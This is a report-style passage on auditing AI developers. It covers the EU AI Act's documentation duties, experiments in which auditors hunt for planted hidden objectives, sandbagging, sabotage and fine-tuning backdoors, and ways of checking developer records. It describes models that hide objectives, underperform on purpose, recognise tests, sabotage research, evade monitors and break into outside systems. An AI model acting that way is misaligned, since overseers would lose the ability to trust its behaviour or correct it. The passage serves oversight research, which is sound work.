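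In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no frontier company appeared to have gone beyond the minimal level on training data. They then used the three levels to interpret the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access. Their middle level is meant to match the "state of the art", so it requires no more information about training data than the minimal level. This accurately reflects current practice, but it bases the standard on what companies are willing to share.

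### Graded documents in EU law

The EU's AI Act also grades documents, in this case by who may read them. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027. A provider must prepare:

- **A public summary of the training content.** The official template asks for the main datasets, the most heavily scraped websites and broad size ranges. It also asks how the provider removed illegal content. Most hazardous biology is legal, so a provider could complete the form without mentioning it.
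- **Information for companies that build on the model.** This covers what the model can do, its limits and how to integrate it.
- **Technical documentation for the authorities.** Annex XI of the Act lists its contents, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the origin of the data, how the provider cleaned and filtered it, and the computing power used. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must add their evaluation results and details of adversarial testing. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for enforcing these rules, can request the documentation.

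The Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines most of the non-public items in one document and marks who may receive each. Companies can sign the code or show in another way that they comply. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the two non-public documents but not from the public summary.

Annex XI would give the AI Office a description of the filter for hazardous biology text, which is roughly what an evaluator would want before asking for figures. It doesn't require the provider to hand over the dataset or estimate how much hazardous text got through. The Office can ask for more if it needs the information to assess compliance. Unlike an auditor hired by the company, it also has the power to evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. It can do this through an interface or by other technical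 means "including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The Office could not enforce any of this until August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

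Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 providers received requests and that the copyright requests were aimed especially at companies that had not published a training summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks. If so, some providers had not published even the training summary, the least detailed of the documents, a year after the duty began.

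The EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic allow a direct comparison of published and requested information. They followed the summer's incidents in which the companies' agents broke into outside systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, states that the Office sent the requests because it judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Office asked about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers the incidents. The reported requests so far have been for information, and it isn't clear whether the Office will later ask for code.

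### Have longer cards closed the gap?

A developer could fairly object that much of this criticism is out of date. Model cards can now run to several hundred pages, compared with the two-page record of 2019, and companies publish some embarrassing facts about training. For example, Anthropic disclosed the error that let its reward code read its models' reasoning.

Longer model cards have closed part of the gap with full documentation, mainly for test results and less for training. Claude 4's card was already about 120 pages long when Anthropic scored 80% on safeguards and zero on the composition of its training data in the index. Anthropic may well score higher in the next index, but the length of its card alone is not evidence that it will.

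A longer model card also can't replace records that an auditor can search. A 300-page card with one transcript per page would show readers 300 transcripts, while Anthropic searched about 481 million when it looked for further incidents. Someone would still have to choose the 300, and that choice could affect what readers conclude. Examples that Anthropic withheld from its public risk report lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

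Companies normally publish a model card when they release a model, so some models that they use internally and never release have no card. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose that developers disclose these internal models' capabilities, how staff use them and what safeguards apply, among other things. Some of this could go into public system cards and the rest into private reports to regulators.

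### Would full records bury the auditor?

The opposite worry is that an auditor who receives everything will be unable to make sense of it. The AI Office is an obvious example. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or roughly one for each provider that reportedly received a request.

The 36 staff could probably read all the documents. If 30 providers each sent 5,000 pages, and all 36 read 30 pages an hour for seven hours a day, they would finish in about 20 working days, with no time for other work. They would still have to search the training data and transcripts rather than read them.

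AI systems can help with the reading, but perhaps least with the parts an auditor of development records needs. Wan and colleagues compared how well an AI agent and their own team found information about six companies. On average, the agent found information the team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information the team had found on eight. But it added almost nothing on the upstream indicators, and at some companies it missed information on as many as eight of them. The researchers think this is because facts about training tend to be deep inside a few long documents, while facts about use are scattered across many web pages. The agent ran on Claude 4, so a current model would probably do better. The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, which experts had to weed out.

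A better way to avoid overload is to start from particular claims. If the developer says it filtered out hazardous biology, the auditor would first request the filter's test results. If they covered only English, she would ask for results in other languages, and if the developer had none, she would run her own search. She might need only a few dozen pages and one query. This method limits her to subjects the developer chose to mention, so she should reserve some time for subjects that the card omits.

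How much information auditors get should also depend on how much time they have. Charnock and colleagues point out that detailed records lose much of their value in a short evaluation. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, an auditor might learn more from a good estimate of the hazardous text in each language than from access to the whole dataset.

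## Experiments on whether more information makes audits better

When an ordinary audit finds no serious fault, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. They can then compare auditors who have development information with auditors who don't.

### Anthropic's auditing game

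In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) says the model exploited systematic biases in reward models. One symptom was recommending bottled water too often. Marks and colleagues created the model by training it on synthetic documents about such biases and teaching it to exploit them. They then trained it not to reveal its objective under questioning.

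Three of the four teams found the objective, and all three had the model's weights and training data. Goyal and colleagues note that the fourth team could only query the model through an interface.

Of the four teams, only the one limited to queries failed. Supporters of outside-the-box access would hope for this result, but it is weak evidence. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be this one. The team may also have been less skilled than the others, or less lucky in its first guesses.

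The game can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the weights either, because the successful teams had both. The data was also unusually helpful, since it included documents describing the biases that the model exploited. In the GPT-4o case, an auditor searching OpenAI's data would have found thumbs-up ratings and still had to work out how they affected the model.

Finally, the game included no benign models. A team that suspected every model would have been right, so the game could not measure false alarms.

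### Repeating the game with AI agents

Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and experts are hard to recruit in large numbers, but an AI agent can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that could chat with the model, examine its internal workings and run a semantic search of the training data, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

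Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the semantic search were key to winning. This is better evidence for the value of training data than the human game. But Anthropic used this game while developing the agent, so the result may not hold for other models. It also warned that its agents sometimes failed in ways people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. Tools that help an agent may therefore not help a human auditor.

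An agent can also hardly use information it has. Anthropic's published summary of one run lists a search of the training data from turn 126 to turn 130. The agent spent most of the rest of the run, which went on until at least turn 780, testing the model's behaviour.

### Auditing models with and without their training data

The clearest comparison so far comes from a different problem, detecting malicious fine-tuning. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a malicious customer can use this to remove safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an AI auditor could tell harmful fine-tuned models from harmless ones. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits of each of the eight harmful and five harmless models with every set of tools.

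| What the auditor could use | Harmful models caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms | Overall separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data and queries | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Training data, queries and a test the auditor could adapt | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
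| The same, with summaries of all the data and a programming tool | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Overall separation is the chance that a harmful model gets a higher risk score than a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. (Researchers call this measure AUROC.)

With queries alone, the auditor did little better than guessing. Many of the harmful models behaved well on ordinary questions and misbehaved only when a prompt took a particular form. The auditor could often learn this form from the training examples and adapt the standard test to it, which more than doubled the share of harmful models it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. This is one of the uses that Casper and colleagues predicted for development information.

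More information did not always help. Giving auditors queries as well as training data lowered the overall separation from 0.849 to 0.788. The audit's structure also mattered. A lead agent that reviewed ten separate audits, which used only data and queries, caught 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

False alarms matter because most fine-tuned models are probably harmless. Suppose that 5 in 100 are harmful. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the best-equipped auditor would catch about 2.8 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 1 of the other 95, so roughly three quarters of its alarms would be correct. At 5%, it would catch 3 and wrongly flag 4.75, so most of its alarms would be wrong.

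The experiment has only five harmless models, audited 100 times in total, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. The order of the rows is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages. Some false alarms were also debatable. For example, one harmless model was trained on the educational version of the insecure code, which Egler and colleagues accept could be harmful in some contexts.

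The experiment may also overstate how useful training data would be in an audit of a whole model. The auditor could compare the fine-tuned model with the original, and any new fault had to come from one dataset. In pretraining, the relevant examples might be a few hundred documents in a billion. Even in the experiment's easier setting, the auditor did worst on subliminal learning, where the data consists of innocent-looking numbers.

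### Test results, transcripts and deployment details

Other experiments provide some evidence on the remaining kinds of record, although most had a different purpose. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an investigating agent various tools for finding these behaviours. The agent never received the training data, but in one version it could read summaries and transcripts of 50 conversations that another automated auditor, Petri, had already held with the model. An auditor is in a similar position when a developer shares its internal test results.

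The agent did slightly worse overall with the Petri results, identifying the hidden behaviour in 30.9% of runs, compared with 35.5% when it could only chat with the model. It detected deference to users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri's results. This is good evidence that test results can anchor an investigation, though human auditors may be less easily led. Petri's standard tests also concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, so they were a poor guide to many of these behaviours.

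*AuditBench* also suggests a use for information about training methods. The most successful tool had a second model write openings for the target model to continue as plain text. It found 86.6% of the behaviours that researchers had planted with synthetic documents in models given the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess. For models that had learned from example conversations and been given the stronger kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who knew how a model was trained could choose her tools better and would know when to distrust a clean result, though Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this directly.

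*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of reading transcripts rather than only summaries. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work and mixed them with two benign ones. An Anthropic researcher, working from an automated agent's results, correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent's summary report and average scores had exposed only one of the saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The averages had obscured these clear examples because they covered thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder faults. An auditor who receives only a developer's averages could therefore miss even a saboteur that, like these, is not trying to hide.

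The one direct test of deployment information is *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), which gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, then measured how hard it was to tell the auditor's test conversations from real use. The realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which the models cheated did not change significantly. More realistic tests are still useful if models behave differently when they recognise a test, but this is a smaller benefit than finding a new fault.

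### Exchange rates between access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied the related question of whether an auditor who lacks one resource can make up for it with another. The resources were access to the model's internals, data and computing power. By data they mean queries to the model or transcripts of its answers, not training data. By computing power they mean the size of the probe, a small neural network that carries out the audit. They left out documentation and logs, but say that others could extend the method to them.

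The researchers ran each audit with many combinations of resources and drew curves connecting the combinations that worked equally well. These curves show how much of one resource can replace another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor who sees one hidden layer of a model and sends 100 queries does as well as one who sees only outputs and sends 500. At that level of quality, seeing the layer replaces 400 queries. If no number of queries lets the auditor who sees only outputs do as well, the company can't offer more queries in place of the layer.

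In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Sending more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least with reasonably large probes, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because everything the auditor wants to know is in the outputs. If she splits n queries equally between the groups, the sampling error in the gap is roughly

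2σ ÷ √n

where σ is the spread of predictions within each group. Four times as many queries would halve the error, and looking inside the model would add little.

By contrast, extra queries could not replace access to the model's internals when the task was to detect manipulation. Here a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to another input, chosen to look plausible. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, the same as guessing, however many queries it had. Including the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer closest to the output added 0.06, and the layer closest to the input added another 0.05.

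Lie detection fell in between. Using large language models with up to 72 billion parameters, Goyal and colleagues compared probes that saw different numbers of transcripts:

| Access | Transcripts | Separation of lies from honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 3,000 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 100 | 0.92 |
| One hidden layer | 3,000 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the missing layer. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and deeper layers added 0.01 or less on average. Mistral was the exception among the four models: more transcripts could replace its hidden layers, and deeper layers kept helping. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 0.67 on new kinds. The trade-off between transcripts and layer access measured in one experiment could therefore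 mislead an auditor looking for a different fault.

Other results suggest that deeper access is not always better. In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered the model's internals did worse than the best tools that only prompted it. Anthropic reports a separate experiment in which agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted its behaviour no better than agents that only read the transcript.

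### Should auditors begin with black-box access?

Cen and Alur make the best case for modest access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, and more only where the audit's purpose requires it. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the training settings and random starting weights, so auditors can use data and training methods to identify what might go wrong but need the trained model to see how it behaves. Black-box queries also cost less than other kinds of access, reveal fewer trade secrets and less private data, and let a regulator run one standard test on many companies' systems.

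For some audits, testing the system's outputs is enough. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. An auditor can estimate those rates by running applications through the tool, and seeing the training code would add little to the estimates.

Cen and Alur accept that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Around 2017, for example, part of Facebook's feed ranking gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's staff found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting.

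They decide how much further access to give an auditor by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes either that the system complies with a rule or that it doesn't, and sets the false-alarm rate she will tolerate. She needs more access if her evidence could not overturn the presumption even if the presumption were wrong. The presumption also affects what companies will share, because a company gains nothing by handing over evidence if it is already presumed to comply, but has a good reason to if it is presumed not to.

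This is a sensible way to limit access, but it relies on the auditor being able to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. But in the manipulation experiment, which Cen also worked on, an auditor could not tell from outputs alone that a developer had swapped the answers. A model that recognises tests could also mislead the auditor without its developer's help.

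Charnock and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". They argue that a backdoor may be very hard to find with black-box access even if the auditor has the full dataset. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the auditor in the experiment by Egler and colleagues identified a backdoor's trigger in a fine-tuning dataset and then confirmed its effect through ordinary queries. Charnock and colleagues are probably right about backdoors hidden in pretraining data.

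They also allow for partial substitution, such as giving evaluators richer information when time is short. Whether one resource can replace another therefore depends on the fault, and a company that refuses a request should have to show that its alternative works for that fault.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave human auditors some development records and withheld others at random. Comparing real audits can't fill the gap, since they differ in subject as well as access, as METR's two reviews of Anthropic did. A proper experiment would use the same pool of models and auditors throughout and randomise five items separately for each audit:

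- a description of the training method, including the log of repairs
- source code and hyperparameters
- training data, with its provenance
- internal test results and transcripts
- deployment details

This gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations, from no records to all of them. Every auditor would have the same access to the model and the same number of hours, so time spent reading records would leave less time for testing, as in a real audit. No auditor should see the same model twice.

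The models would need a range of faults, including some from ordinary training mistakes, such as a badly weighted reward. If researchers planted every fault by training the model on documents that described it, training data would look more useful to auditors than it is. At least half the models should have no serious fault, and some of those should have harmless oddities.

These experiments need to include sound models because auditors often wrongly flag them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors looked for models that hid their abilities. In the first phase, they wrongly flagged all three benign models. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that an AI auditor correctly reported no hidden quirk in an ordinary model only about half the time. More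 records could make this worse by giving auditors more to be suspicious about. An auditor who makes 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The experiment should measure more than whether the auditor finds the fault:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of faulty models in which the auditor identifies the right fault |
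| False alarms | Share of sound models in which she reports a serious fault |
| Cause | Whether she names the reward, setting or data responsible |
| Confidence | Whether findings she calls 90% likely are right about 90% of the time |
| Time | Hours until she reports the right fault, and hours spent on false leads |

Cause deserves its own row because development records may help most there, as with the flattering chatbot.

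If an item raises the detection rate from 40% to 60%, the researchers would need roughly 95 audits of faulty models with the item and 95 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because each audit randomises all five items, the same 190 audits can estimate the average effect of each one. Measuring how items work together, such as whether code helps more when the auditor also has the data, would take many more audits.

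The time required depends on how thorough the audits are. Taylor and colleagues allowed 160 person-hours for five models in the first phase of their final game, or 32 hours per model. At that rate, 190 audits would take 6,080 hours, more than three years of one person's work, and auditing an equal number of sound models would double that. Agents require much less human labor, and Egler and colleagues used them to run more than 1,400 audits. Researchers could run the full experiment with agents first, then use human auditors to test the one or two items that seemed to make the most difference.

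## Checking that the information is true and complete

Development records help an auditor only if they are accurate and nothing important is missing. They can mislead her in four ways:

- A record can be false, and someone at the company knows it. For example, a developer might list one training dataset when it used another.
- A record can be missing, like the transcripts that Anthropic's first search for incidents overlooked.
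- A record can be accurate but describe a different model or training run. A developer might hand over test results for a checkpoint that it later trained further.
- The developer can be wrong about its own work. For eleven months Anthropic did not notice that some traffic was bypassing its biological-weapons classifiers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it then made an earlier risk assessment less favourable.

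Detailed questions often expose honest mistakes, but they may not expose a lie, because the person answering has a reason to protect it. The auditor's options, from weakest to strongest, are to accept an attestation, review documents, interview staff, check samples she chooses, re-run part of the work, or ask for a cryptographic proof.

### What OpenAI asserted about GPT-5

In 2025 METR spent three weeks testing gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. It wanted to know whether the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage AI development or deceive researchers about its abilities, or copy itself and operate outside anyone's control.

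The model seemed far from able to do any of this. METR estimated that it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 15 minutes. An automated monitor read 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. But the model sometimes reasoned about being in a test, and once identified the exact test environment. METR had not taken rigorous countermeasures, so it accepted that a sufficiently capable model could have faked the results.

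To address this, METR asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 summarises some of the answers:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or make METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning in the chain of thought |
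| The model was not suddenly much better at underperforming on purpose or sabotaging research | Its measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect its reasoning to be harder to monitor |
| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

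METR thought that faking the results undetected would have required an unlikely leap in ability, and OpenAI's answers gave it no reason to suspect one. METR concluded that all three dangers were unlikely, with some margin for further development. In its progress report for that summer, it wrote that the answers had made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

But METR could not tell from the answers what had happened in training. "No known evidence" would be true even if nobody had looked. "No direct training pressure" leaves room for indirect pressure, such as when training on polished visible answers also changes how the model words its reasoning. Readers of METR's public report know even less. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language, but that this did not affect its conclusions.

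An attestation is more useful if the developer also has to state how it knows. METR required this in a similar checklist for Anthropic, reproduced in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). One item asked Anthropic to confirm that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and that the company had run monitoring that should have detected such behavior. The auditor can then ask to see the monitoring.

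In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR updated answers for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) warned that readers should not treat the result as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. It also wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not establish whether training was merely making models better at evading OpenAI's monitors. Establishing this would require deep access to internal systems.

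### Documents and interviews

An auditor can find contradictions and weak arguments by reading a developer's documents, but she usually can't tell whether the facts in them are right. For example, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could criticise its reasoning but couldn't check it against the underlying records.

Asking for more detail can expose an honest mistake. In its checklist for the 2025 review, Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's chain of thought. METR's question about the extent of this pressure led Anthropic to investigate. The company found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its risk report. METR had no access to the training code and did not find the problem itself.

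The same approach worked less well for effective compute. METR asked how Anthropic had estimated the increase between models and received some details of the method, but still could not verify the estimates.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers.

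One interview is weak evidence, especially if the person volunteered. More interviews would make a lie harder to maintain, because several people would have to tell the same story. They would be less useful for catching a mistake that everyone at the company believed. Interviews are also better for establishing what staff did than for estimating risk. Even so, according to METR, Anthropic based its February 2026 judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models scored too high on most of its autonomy tests for the results to be informative.

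### Letting the auditor choose the sample

An auditor who can open the records herself can make spot checks. Suppose that 1% of a developer's records are false and she checks 300 at random. The chance that she finds at least one false record is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This holds whether there are 100,000 records or 100 million, but it assumes that she recognises every false record she sees. If she notices only half of them, her chance falls to about 78%.

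The calculation is invalid if the developer chooses the 300 records. A dishonest developer would leave out the false ones, so even a careful reading of the rest would not find them. Even an honest developer might choose its best-organised records, which are probably also its most accurate.

Random selection doesn't help much if the developer has already removed records from the pool. Suppose there are 100,000 records, of which 1,000 are false, and the developer removes 900 of the false ones. About 0.1% of the remaining records are false, so an auditor who checks 300 at random has only a 26% chance of finding one. She therefore needs a numbered list of all the records before she draws her sample, and some independent evidence that the list is complete.

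Computing power can provide that evidence. Suppose a company's chips ran for 120 million hours over a few months, and the training runs and other jobs it disclosed account for 110 million. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing 10 million hours amount to

10⁷ × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The unaccounted-for hours are enough to train an undisclosed model above the EU's threshold, although they are only 8% of the total. Failed jobs or poor record-keeping could also explain the gap, so the auditor would have to ask about it.

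Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of compute accounting, along with random sampling of logs and protected channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Auditors have recently gained more freedom to choose what they examine. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic could still redact non-public information from METR's November review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made such redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

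### Proving what data a model trained on

A stronger check is to repeat some of the developer's work. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to test whether a particular dataset really produced a particular model without repeating the whole training run. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The procedure then has five steps:

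1. Before training, the developer computes a cryptographic hash of every item in the dataset. It combines these with a short random number and hashes the result to produce a "seed", which determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one letter in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent another dataset later that fits the same checkpoints.
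2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It holds back the last part of the shuffled data for comparison. It could also give the auditor hashes of the checkpoints, so that it couldn't alter them later without her noticing.
3. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came just before it.
4. She uses the same measurements to look for data that the developer claims to have used but left out.
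5. She re-runs training between selected pairs of checkpoints and checks that she gets nearly the same weights. They won't match exactly because of small variations in the hardware.

The third step works because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just seen. The measure of memorisation is

average loss on held-back text − loss on the passage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passage and the held-back text both have an average loss of 3.10 before the model trains on the passage. Afterwards the held-back text has a loss of 3.08 and the passage has a loss of 2.98, so memorisation, the gap between them, has jumped from 0 to 0.10. If passages from the claimed data show no such jump, the checkpoint probably didn't come from training on them.

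For the fourth step, the auditor finds the jump that 10% of held-back passages fall below. Passages that the developer secretly skipped should behave like held-back text, so about 10% of them should also fall below this mark. If 4% of all the claimed passages do, the developer can have skipped at most about 40% of them (0.04 ÷ 0.10). The true share may be lower, since some passages may have been hard to memorise, but the auditor could use a high figure to decide which stretch to re-run.

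Choi and colleagues tested the procedure against several kinds of cheating, mainly on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. In one, a developer joins the start of one training run to the end of another to hide data in the gap. This produced an unusually large change in the weights, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorised the earlier data. Checkpoints invented to smooth over the gap failed the memorisation test.

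Secretly adding data was harder to catch, because the auditor can't test for memorisation of text she has never seen. But when the researchers added 5% computer code to one stretch of training, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and re-running that stretch with only the declared data gave a different result.

The memorisation and ordering tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute if the auditor samples 1% of the data. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, that would be about 5 × 10²³ operations, enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches, so re-running one would add nearly 6% of the original training compute.

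The method has serious gaps. It could miss a modest amount of extra data added during a few stretches of training, so it would almost certainly miss the 250 poisoned documents that can plant a backdoor. A developer might also hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported. The memorisation effect grew stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training, when some developers use their most carefully selected data.

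The procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data as it trains, so the developer can't fix the dataset in advance. An auditor could still re-run the grader on saved attempts, but this would check the rewards without proving that the attempts led to the final model.

Choi and colleagues call their tests an opening proposal. The tests fall short of a full cryptographic proof, which would establish mathematically that the stated data and code produced the model, but which they considered impractically slow. Three years later, in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact without revealing the data behind it, probably had to become more efficient before auditors could rely on them for large computations. Even with proof of what data was used in training, an auditor would still have to decide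 whether that data was dangerous.

### How much each level of audit takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues combine these methods into four "AI Assurance Levels", or AALs. An auditor at a higher level has more access, spends more time and accepts less on the company's word. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates:

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What she could still miss |
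|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells her | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the areas she samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving her | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
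| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampering with hardware before it reaches the company |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That the cryptography and other verification tools are sound | Entirely new ways to evade them |

The GPT-5 evaluation was roughly at AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice. They wanted the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, an auditor would repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and confirm that the model she examined is the one customers use, so she would be less likely to be misled by accurate records of the wrong model. METR's later work at Anthropic, which included months of access and conversations with researchers,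 has some features of AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. AAL-3 would need detailed compute records backed by something like proof of training. AAL-4 would also require making unannounced inspections, using several independent audit teams, and destroying some chips to look for tampering. They suggested that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

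Cotra worries that discussing verification is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. This is a good objection to auditing a claim such as "the risk is very low", but a weaker one to auditing narrower claims about development. An auditor can check whether a grader received the chain of thought, or whether a filter ran on a dataset, without deciding how to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

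### Checking records against one another

Even without the most advanced methods, an auditor can compare records that ought to agree. She can use the training code and settings to work out how many log entries there should be. A reinforcement learning run with 10,000 steps, 1,000 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task should produce 160 million attempts. If the developer supplies 150 million transcripts, she can ask what happened to the other 10 million. The developer may have discarded them for an ordinary reason, but she would not have known from the transcripts alone that any were missing.

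An auditor can run the grader code on saved attempts and compare the scores with those in the log. If the scores differ by more than the grader's normal variation, the developer may have supplied the wrong version of the code, or someone may have changed the log. This is an easy way to look for differences between the training a company intended and the training it carried out.

An auditor can use the model to check the data records. Suppose a developer states that it removed certain virology papers before training. The auditor can compare the model's loss on those papers with its loss on similar papers published after the developer collected its data. A much lower loss on the supposedly removed papers would suggest that the model had seen them, perhaps as copies on another website. If the auditor has the checkpoints, a sudden fall in loss from one to the next would also suggest when the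 model saw them. Similar losses would be only weak evidence that the removal worked, because memorisation fades as training continues.

An auditor can test whether the records describe the right model by sending the same prompts to the audited model and the public product and comparing how often each gives particular answers. The product's system prompt or filters could also cause differences, so she would need to use the same ones for both.

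A developer who falsifies one record may have to falsify several others to match. But records can also agree because they share a mistaken source. If the same engineer writes the training summary, answers the checklist and gives the interview, all three reflect one person's belief. To catch Anthropic's grading error, an auditor would have needed to read the text that reached the grader.

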